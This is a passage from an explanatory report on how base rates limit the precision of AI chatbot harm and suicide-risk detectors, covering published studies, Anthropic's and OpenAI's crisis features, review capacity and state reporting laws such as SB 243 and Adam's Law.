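The version trained on unbalanced data looks much better where harm is rare, but the difference could easily be chance. Of the 532 harmless prompts in the test set, it wrongly flagged one, and the balanced version wrongly flagged five. Given the uncertainty in these false-positive rates, precision at 0.15% prevalence could be anywhere from 12% to 97% for the unbalanced version, and from 6% to 32% for the balanced one.

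The two training sets also differ in size. Each has about 1,170 unsafe prompts, but balancing the data meant discarding nearly 14,000 harmless ones. The detector trained on the unbalanced set may have done better simply because it had 13 times as many harmless prompts to learn from. Some of its advantage may also come from a stricter effective threshold, which an operator could get without retraining. But its precision was higher at most levels of recall, so the threshold probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

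Chu and colleagues describe 7.2% as the natural rate in conversations between people and AI systems. They built their dataset to match a rate reported in ToxicChat, an earlier study of toxic prompts. ToxicChat is also one of the sources for the 8% in *PreAct-Bench*. Nearly half of the unsafe prompts were variants that a language model had generated from safe ones, and most of the others came from an online forum. Annotators confirmed only 48 unsafe prompts among the 21,012 in the original chatbot logs, or 0.23%. The true rate could be higher because they read only the 930 prompts that automatic filters had selected, but the result suggests that 7.2% could be far too high for ordinary use of that chatbot.

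The detector in *TWGuard* classifies single prompts, so its results can't show whether training on unbalanced data would help a detector of cumulative harm. A developer could test this by training two detectors on the same harmful conversations, one with few harmless conversations added and the other with many. The comparison would need several thousand harmless test conversations to detect a difference as small as 0.2% versus 0.9% with any confidence.

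### Varied traffic and false alarms

Thresholds can also fail when harmless traffic is more varied than the data used to set them. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested an alarm that goes off when a safety classifier's recent scores no longer follow their usual pattern. When the harmless prompts came from a mixture of five sources, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

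Before the test, Leong had removed the 62% of creative writing prompts that the classifier scored as unsafe, but the remaining ones still caused most of the false alarms.

The experiment used one classifier and a mix of existing datasets meant to imitate real traffic, and Leong calls the results exploratory. The alarm also detects changes in traffic rather than harm, so the factor of 5.4 can't be assumed to apply to a harm detector's false-positive rate. The same remedy should still work for harm detectors. An operator can set the threshold on a sample of the service's own traffic, including novelists' conversations.

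### Tests on mental-health conversations

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes a filter for detecting mental-health crises in text conversations. For suicide, its recall was 96.7%, its false-positive rate 2.2% and its precision 87.5%. These figures imply that about 14% of the test cases involved suicide. At a prevalence of 0.15%, its precision would be about 6%, or between 4% and 9% given the uncertainty in its false-positive rate. For psychosis, its recall was 96.2% and its false-positive rate 1.0%. Its precision of 94% in the test would also fall to about 6% at a prevalence of 0.07%.

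Preferring false alarms to misses is easier to defend on a test set than in real traffic. *aipsy-judge* (2026) had three language models judge whether each of 3,000 items contained a crisis. They agreed on all but 204, but Claude flagged 16.2% of the items, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. The paper argues that false positives are the right kind of mistake for a first screen because each one only requires a human to take a second look.

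Claude flagged about 165 more of the 3,000 items than GPT-5 did, and reviewing them is little extra work if it catches a suicide plan. But if GPT-5 was right about every item and Claude's extra flags were all false, Claude's false-positive rate would be about 6%. In traffic with a prevalence of 0.15%, it would raise about 41 false flags for every true one. If Claude was right instead, GPT-5 missed about a third of the crises. We can't determine which scenario is closer to the truth from the models' 93% agreement alone.

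*Beyond Simulations* (2026) used real conversations from a mental-health chatbot whose users had agreed to share their data. Clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing how an AI judge had rated them. A conversation counted as positive if the judge flagged it in at least three of four runs. Comparing the judge's ratings with the clinicians' labels gives its precision at the rate of risk among those users, with no need to correct for an assumed prevalence. Of the experiments described here, this one has the design closest to what the operator of a companion app would need.

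Its weakness is that a random sample contains few cases when risk is rare. By the 3/*n* rule, which the study uses, a sample of 600 with no missed risks can only show that the system misses a risk in fewer than 0.5% of all conversations. That limit is more than three times the 0.15% prevalence used above, so a system that missed every true case on a general assistant could still meet it. Six hundred random conversations from such an assistant would contain about one true case on average, with a 41% chance of containing none. A mental-health service should have more cases, which makes the method more practical there. A general assistant would need a much larger sample, or a separate review of flagged conversations to measure precision.

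### Measures that carry over between studies

The suicide filter's 87.5% and *TWGuard*'s 99.2% come from test sets with different shares of harm, so they can't be compared directly. Dividing each detector's recall by its false-positive rate gives a ratio that doesn't depend on the share of harm and can be used to calculate precision at any prevalence.

| Detector | What it judges | Recall ÷ false-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.15% |
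|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TWGuard*, unbalanced training | Single prompts | 500 | 91% | 43% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct in *PreAct-Bench* | Plans of a few steps | 95 | 66% | 12% |
| Suicide filter | Text conversations | 44 | 47% | 6% |
| Neural network for hijacked agents | Finished agent sessions | 15 | 24% | 2% |
| Gemma3-27B in *PreAct-Bench* | Plans of a few steps | 6 | 11% | 0.9% |

At a prevalence of 0.15%, the ratio must be about 666 for half of all flags to be right. None of these detectors reaches that, and *TWGuard*'s 500 depends on a single false flag. The detectors can't be ranked from the table because they were tested on different tasks and different harmless cases. For example, a filter that wrongly flags 0.2% of single prompts could wrongly flag a much larger share of long conversations.

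The ratio also depends on the threshold, and a detector can get a high ratio by catching only the most obvious cases. Researchers can address this by reporting recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only one does so, and it uses a rate of 1%, which is too high for rare harms. At a prevalence of 0.15%, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can't have a precision above 13%, even if it catches every case. The maximum precision rises to 60% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and to 94% at 0.01%.

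Measuring recall at such low false-positive rates takes more harmless cases than most of these studies had. With 825 harmless sessions, a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows less than one false flag, so the highest-scoring harmless session would determine the threshold. Readers can see when this has happened if researchers publish the number of false flags and harmless cases.

Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting precision at stated attack rates, such as 1% to 10%, along with the mix of harmless cases used to calculate it and a separate false-positive rate for each kind of harmless case. Rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% would be more useful for chatbot conversations, because OpenAI's published rates for distress signals range from 0.01% of messages to 0.15% of weekly users.

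## Detectors in use: crisis banners, human review and suicide-risk prediction

Health systems were scoring patients for suicide risk before chatbot companies began flagging conversations, and researchers still disagree about whether the scores are useful. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a review in JAMA Psychiatry, covered 64 models from 17 studies, with more than 14 million participants in five countries. Most of the models had an overall accuracy of at least 80%. But most had a precision of 1% or less for deaths by suicide, so at least 99 of every 100 patients they flagged did not die by suicide in the period studied. The review described the models' accuracy in predicting a future event as "near 0" and concluded that they weren't ready for clinical use.

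A detector with a precision below 1% can still identify a group whose risk is far above average. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* describes a model that scored visits to mental health specialists. Within 90 days, 5.4% of patients in the top 5% of scores attempted suicide and 0.26% died by suicide. This group accounted for 48% of the suicide deaths, which implies a death rate of about 0.027% across all visits, a tenth of the group's rate.

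In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, flagging the top 1% of scores gave 11.1% precision for suicide attempts but only 18.2% recall. A much simpler model had 10.4% precision and 16.0% recall, so the extra complexity improved the results very little.

Precision can be far higher where suicide attempts are common. In *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment, patient self-report*, the best one-month model had a precision of 30.7% among the quarter of patients it rated as highest risk. It ranked patients less accurately than the model in the previous study (AUROC 0.77, compared with 0.86). But at least 7.7% of its sample (a quarter of 30.7%) must have attempted suicide within the month, while the outpatient figures imply a rate of about 0.6% in 90 days.

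### A cheap response to a doubtful flag

Kessler, Bossarte and colleagues (2019), in *Suicide prediction models*, examine the argument that low recall and low precision leave these tools with no clinical value. One reply is that the tools' value depends on what happens to flagged patients. *Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients* modelled American adults with a primary care doctor and compared the cost of two interventions with the health care and social costs of suicide. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, a defence of such tools, reports the precision needed for each intervention if the tool wrongly flagged 5% of patients.

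| Intervention | Precision needed, attempts | Precision needed, deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and phone calls | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The outpatient model's precision figures, 5.4% and 0.26%, meet all four thresholds. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from mental health patients over 90 days and the thresholds from primary care. Still, a precision that looks very low can be enough to justify a few phone calls. The same defence cites an economic study of OxMIS, a tool for people with severe mental illness, which found that giving extra care to patients whose estimated risk of suicide exceeded 1% could save money in England and slightly improve health.

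The defence also concedes that frequent false alarms can lead to "alarm fatigue", in which clinicians stop paying attention. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a review with searches up to October 2024, still describes the role of these models as debated.

The argument for low-burden responses applies only partly to chatbots. A medical model predicts a future act, so a patient counted as a false positive may well have been in danger and survived. *Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt* found that most false positives had many strong risk factors, and recommended outreach for them too. A chatbot detector looks for something already present in the text. Some of the people it wrongly flags also need help, but others, such as novelists working on their fiction, don't benefit from a safety plan.

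### Claude's helpline banner

Anthropic uses a small model, separate from Claude, to scan Claude.ai conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the model finds them, Claude.ai shows a simple banner with helplines for the user's country. Anthropic designed the model to flag fictional scenarios centred on suicide as well, and the company's protocol for suicide and self-harm also covers users who want advice on helping someone else in distress.

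The classifier therefore looks for conversations in which a helpline might be useful, which is a much wider target than users at risk. In an invented example, 1,000 banners reach 150 people with suicidal thoughts, 250 people worried about a friend and 500 people working on fiction, and the other 100 are mistakes. The classifier's precision would be 90% for conversations in which a helpline might be useful and 15% for users at risk. A reader who saw either figure without its definition could badly misjudge the system.

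According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, users can dismiss the banner, which hides it for about two hours. Ignoring it doesn't affect their account, and Anthropic doesn't send conversations to the helplines. Anthropic says it prefers showing unneeded banners to missing cases. The two-hour gap also limits how often a crime writer, for example, sees an unneeded banner.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an error rate for the classifier. It has published scores for Claude's replies. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single test messages that involved clear risk, and in 86% of longer test scenarios. These scores don't measure how accurately the classifier triggers the banner.

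Anthropic (2026) does give figures for account bans, a much harsher response. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but that rate doesn't measure how often bans were wrong, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans.

### OpenAI's routing and alerts

OpenAI's mildest response to a flag is to change the model that answers. Since autumn 2025, ChatGPT has passed some sensitive conversations from other models to ones that OpenAI considers safer. In a press report reposted as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*, Nick Turley, the head of the ChatGPT app, said the switch is temporary and happens message by message. After a false flag, the user gets a reply from a model they hadn't chosen. This can matter to users, and Turley was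 responding to some who had strong feelings about losing GPT-4o's replies.

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also receive alerts. Jackson (2025), in *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, reports that an automated system flags possible self-harm and trained staff then read the exchange. If they find signs of acute distress, they may contact the parents by email, text or push notification, unless the parents have opted out. Parents don't get access to the conversation, and OpenAI says it gives them only the information they need to keep the teenager safe. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* adds that OpenAI might call the police if it thinks a child is in danger and can't reach the parents.

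OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a similar system for adults, launched in May 2026. A user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small, specially trained team then reviews the case. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice with deliberately little detail. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour, according to mHealthSpot's *ChatGPT introduces Trusted Contact feature to alert loved ones about self-harm discussions*.

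OpenAI handles threats to other people separately. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, it said that a small team reviews these cases and may alert the police to imminent threats of serious harm. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police because it considered them especially private. OpenAI has since described its criteria for referring potential violence as flexible, because a user may not spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. Flexible criteria should catch more real threats but also produce more mistaken referrals.

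OpenAI acknowledges that its alerts will sometimes be wrong, but it appears not to have published how often. Its reviewers already judge the flags, and the share they uphold is their estimate of the detector's precision. OpenAI could publish that share without revealing anything about any user.

All these systems look for self-harm, acute distress or violence. The woman with the noise diary would probably never have triggered one of them.

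### When to act on a flag

Elkan's rule for a single case also works for flags as a group, with precision in place of the case's probability of harm. If *B* is the benefit of acting on a true flag and *C* the cost of acting on a false one, the average gain per flag is precision × *B* minus (1 − precision) × *C*. This is positive when:

precision > C / (C + B)

The costs and benefits in the next table are invented, with the annoyance of one unneeded banner as the unit.

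| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Benefit of a true alarm | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Message to a relative | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Police visit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

At a prevalence of 0.15%, the detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of 2.6%, which is high enough for showing a crisis banner but far too low for anything else. With the stricter threshold from the earlier comparison, precision is 47%, which would justify sending a message to a relative but is slightly too low to justify a police visit.

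The answers depend heavily on the invented values. If a banner shown to a suicidal person is worth only 20 units, perhaps because most people ignore it, the precision needed rises to 4.8% and the first detector no longer meets it. It is uncertain whether a police visit helps suicidal people on average, since it may save one person and frighten or endanger another. If visits did them more harm than good on average, no level of precision would justify sending the police.

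Precision is also an average over all flags, and the least certain flags are correct much less often than the average. If an operator with a million users moves from the strict threshold to the lower one, the change adds 450 true flags and about 48,900 false ones. Only 0.9% of the added flags are correct, although overall precision is 2.6%. If a response needed 2% precision to do more good than harm, an operator who checked only the average would approve the lower threshold, even though nearly all the added flags would do more harm than good.

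The rule also leaves out people the detector never flags. Someone who hears that ChatGPT may contact relatives might stop writing about suicide, and then neither the chatbot nor a reviewer could help. Trusted Contact reduces this problem because users choose whether to join and who is contacted.

### A second check

An operator can raise precision by checking each flag again before making an expensive response. Suppose both checks have 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. The second check runs only on cases the first has flagged, so the combined recall is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the combined false-positive rate is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. At a prevalence of 0.15%, precision rises from 2.6% to about 33%.

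Two checks rarely err independently, because they are usually based on the same text. If a detector mistakes a convincing suicide note in a novel for a real one, a reviewer who sees only that page could easily do the same. In the early-warning study, the patients the model wrongly flagged resembled real cases in many ways, so a doctor reading the same records might also have worried about them.

Suppose the second check wrongly upholds 30% of the first one's false flags instead of 5%. It may also uphold about 98% of the true flags, because the first check mostly finds obvious cases. Recall would then be 88%, higher than if the two checks' errors were independent, but precision would be only about 8%. In the invented table, that precision would rule out messaging a relative.

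A second check helps more if it uses evidence the detector didn't use. A reviewer could read the whole conversation when the detector scored only part of it, or look for earlier chats that show the user is writing a novel. Asking the user may work better still. Trusted Contact warns users before the review, which gives a novelist a chance to explain, if the reviewers can see the answer.

Human review also has to be affordable. In the earlier example, with 800 million weekly users and five minutes per flag, reading every flag from the first check would take about 85,000 full-time reviewers. A second automated check whose errors are independent of the first's would leave about 3 million cases for people to read. Reading them would still take about 6,200 reviewers, and two out of three cases would be false alarms.

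OpenAI's "small team" can't be reviewing cases on this scale. A hundred people working full time at the same speed could read 48,000 cases a week. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% is right, even a perfect detector would flag 25 times as many cases as those hundred people could read.

Restricting alerts to people who have signed up greatly reduces the number of cases to review. If 8 million users had named a trusted contact and the system flagged 0.15% of them each week, 25 reviewers could read every case. If it flagged 5.13%, as the invented detector would, about 855 reviewers would be needed. OpenAI's team must therefore be working with few participants, a very strict threshold or both. A very strict threshold would miss many people who need help, and a low rate of false alarms wouldn't reveal this.

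### What the law requires operators to do

The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that California's governor signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI's public support. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. From 1 July 2027, it applies when the operator of a companion chatbot that admits children finds a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the operator must then give the child a direct way to reach a crisis helpline, notify a parent whose account is linked (provided this doesn't put the child at risk of serious harm), or do both.

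These two responses need very different levels of precision, because a helpline link does little harm when the operator is wrong, while a mistaken message to a parent could expose something the child wanted to keep private. Since the law allows either, an operator with a poor detector can offer the link widely and message parents only in the clearest cases. The law sets no minimum precision or recall for deciding that a threat is credible.

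Adam's Law also contains measures that need no harm detector. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child's sessions are limited to an hour each and two hours a day in total, and the chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation into the next (the memory rule has exceptions for those aged 16 and over). These limits may address cumulative harm more directly than a suicide alert does, because they restrict the long and repeated conversations in which it develops. But they apply to every child, including the great majority who would have come to no harm. Under the cost rule, this is equivalent to flagging everyone, so precision equals prevalence and the limits make sense only if they burden each child very little.

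### Why referral counts don't measure prevalence

California's earlier chatbot law, SB 243, will produce the first official counts of crisis referral notices. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year, beginning on 1 July 2027. They must give the number of notices they issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. They must also report their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will post data from the reports online. Adam's Law leaves this reporting duty in place.

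Oregon and Washington have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Both laws require operators to publish their own figures. Oregon's deadline is 31 December each year (Oregon Legislature, *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary*). Mayer Brown (2026) reports that Washington's disclosure covers the previous calendar year.

A referral count is the number of flags that led to a notice. Suppose two companies each have a million users in a week, including 1,500 who are suicidal. Company A uses the detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and Company B uses the stricter threshold, with 60% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. Each flagged user gets one notice.

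| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal users | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Referred correctly | 1,350 | 900 |
| Referred by mistake | 49,925 | 999 |
| Missed | 150 | 600 |
| Referrals reported | 51,275 | 1,899 |

Company A reports 27 times as many referrals, though its users are no more likely to be suicidal. The count alone doesn't show that its service is more dangerous or more caring. A company worried about bad press could reduce its count by raising its threshold, but it would then miss more people.

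Real counts will be even harder to compare, because the laws require companies to count notices rather than people. Under Claude's two-hour rule, someone who writes about suicide all afternoon might add three notices to the total. The same person could add 50 at a company that attaches a helpline number to every reply. Banners shown to novelists and worried friends may also count, and companies don't have to report the number of users or conversations.

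Hanson, in *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, expects the reports to be inaccurate mainly because language models miss passive suicidal thoughts. In one test she describes, a user wrote of wondering about death without knowing how or when it would happen, and the chatbot treated this as philosophy and gave no crisis resources. Such misses are more serious for the people involved, but false flags probably distort the count more because suicidal users are so rare. Company A, for example, misses 150 people and wrongly refers almost 50,000.

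SB 243 requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", but it doesn't say which methods qualify or how accurate they must be. An earlier draft, summarised in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have required operators to report different numbers: how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users, and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The first would have been another count of flags, but the second would have measured something the chatbot did, which is closer to harm. The final law dropped the second number and a requirement for regular independent audits, though Adam's Law brings back audits for child safety.

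The public can't estimate prevalence from a referral count without also knowing the number of different people referred, the number of users, the detector's recall, and its precision on a random sample of flags. SB 243 doesn't require operators to report any of these. It also requires reports to include "only the information listed", so an operator that measured its detector's precision would probably have to publish the figure elsewhere.
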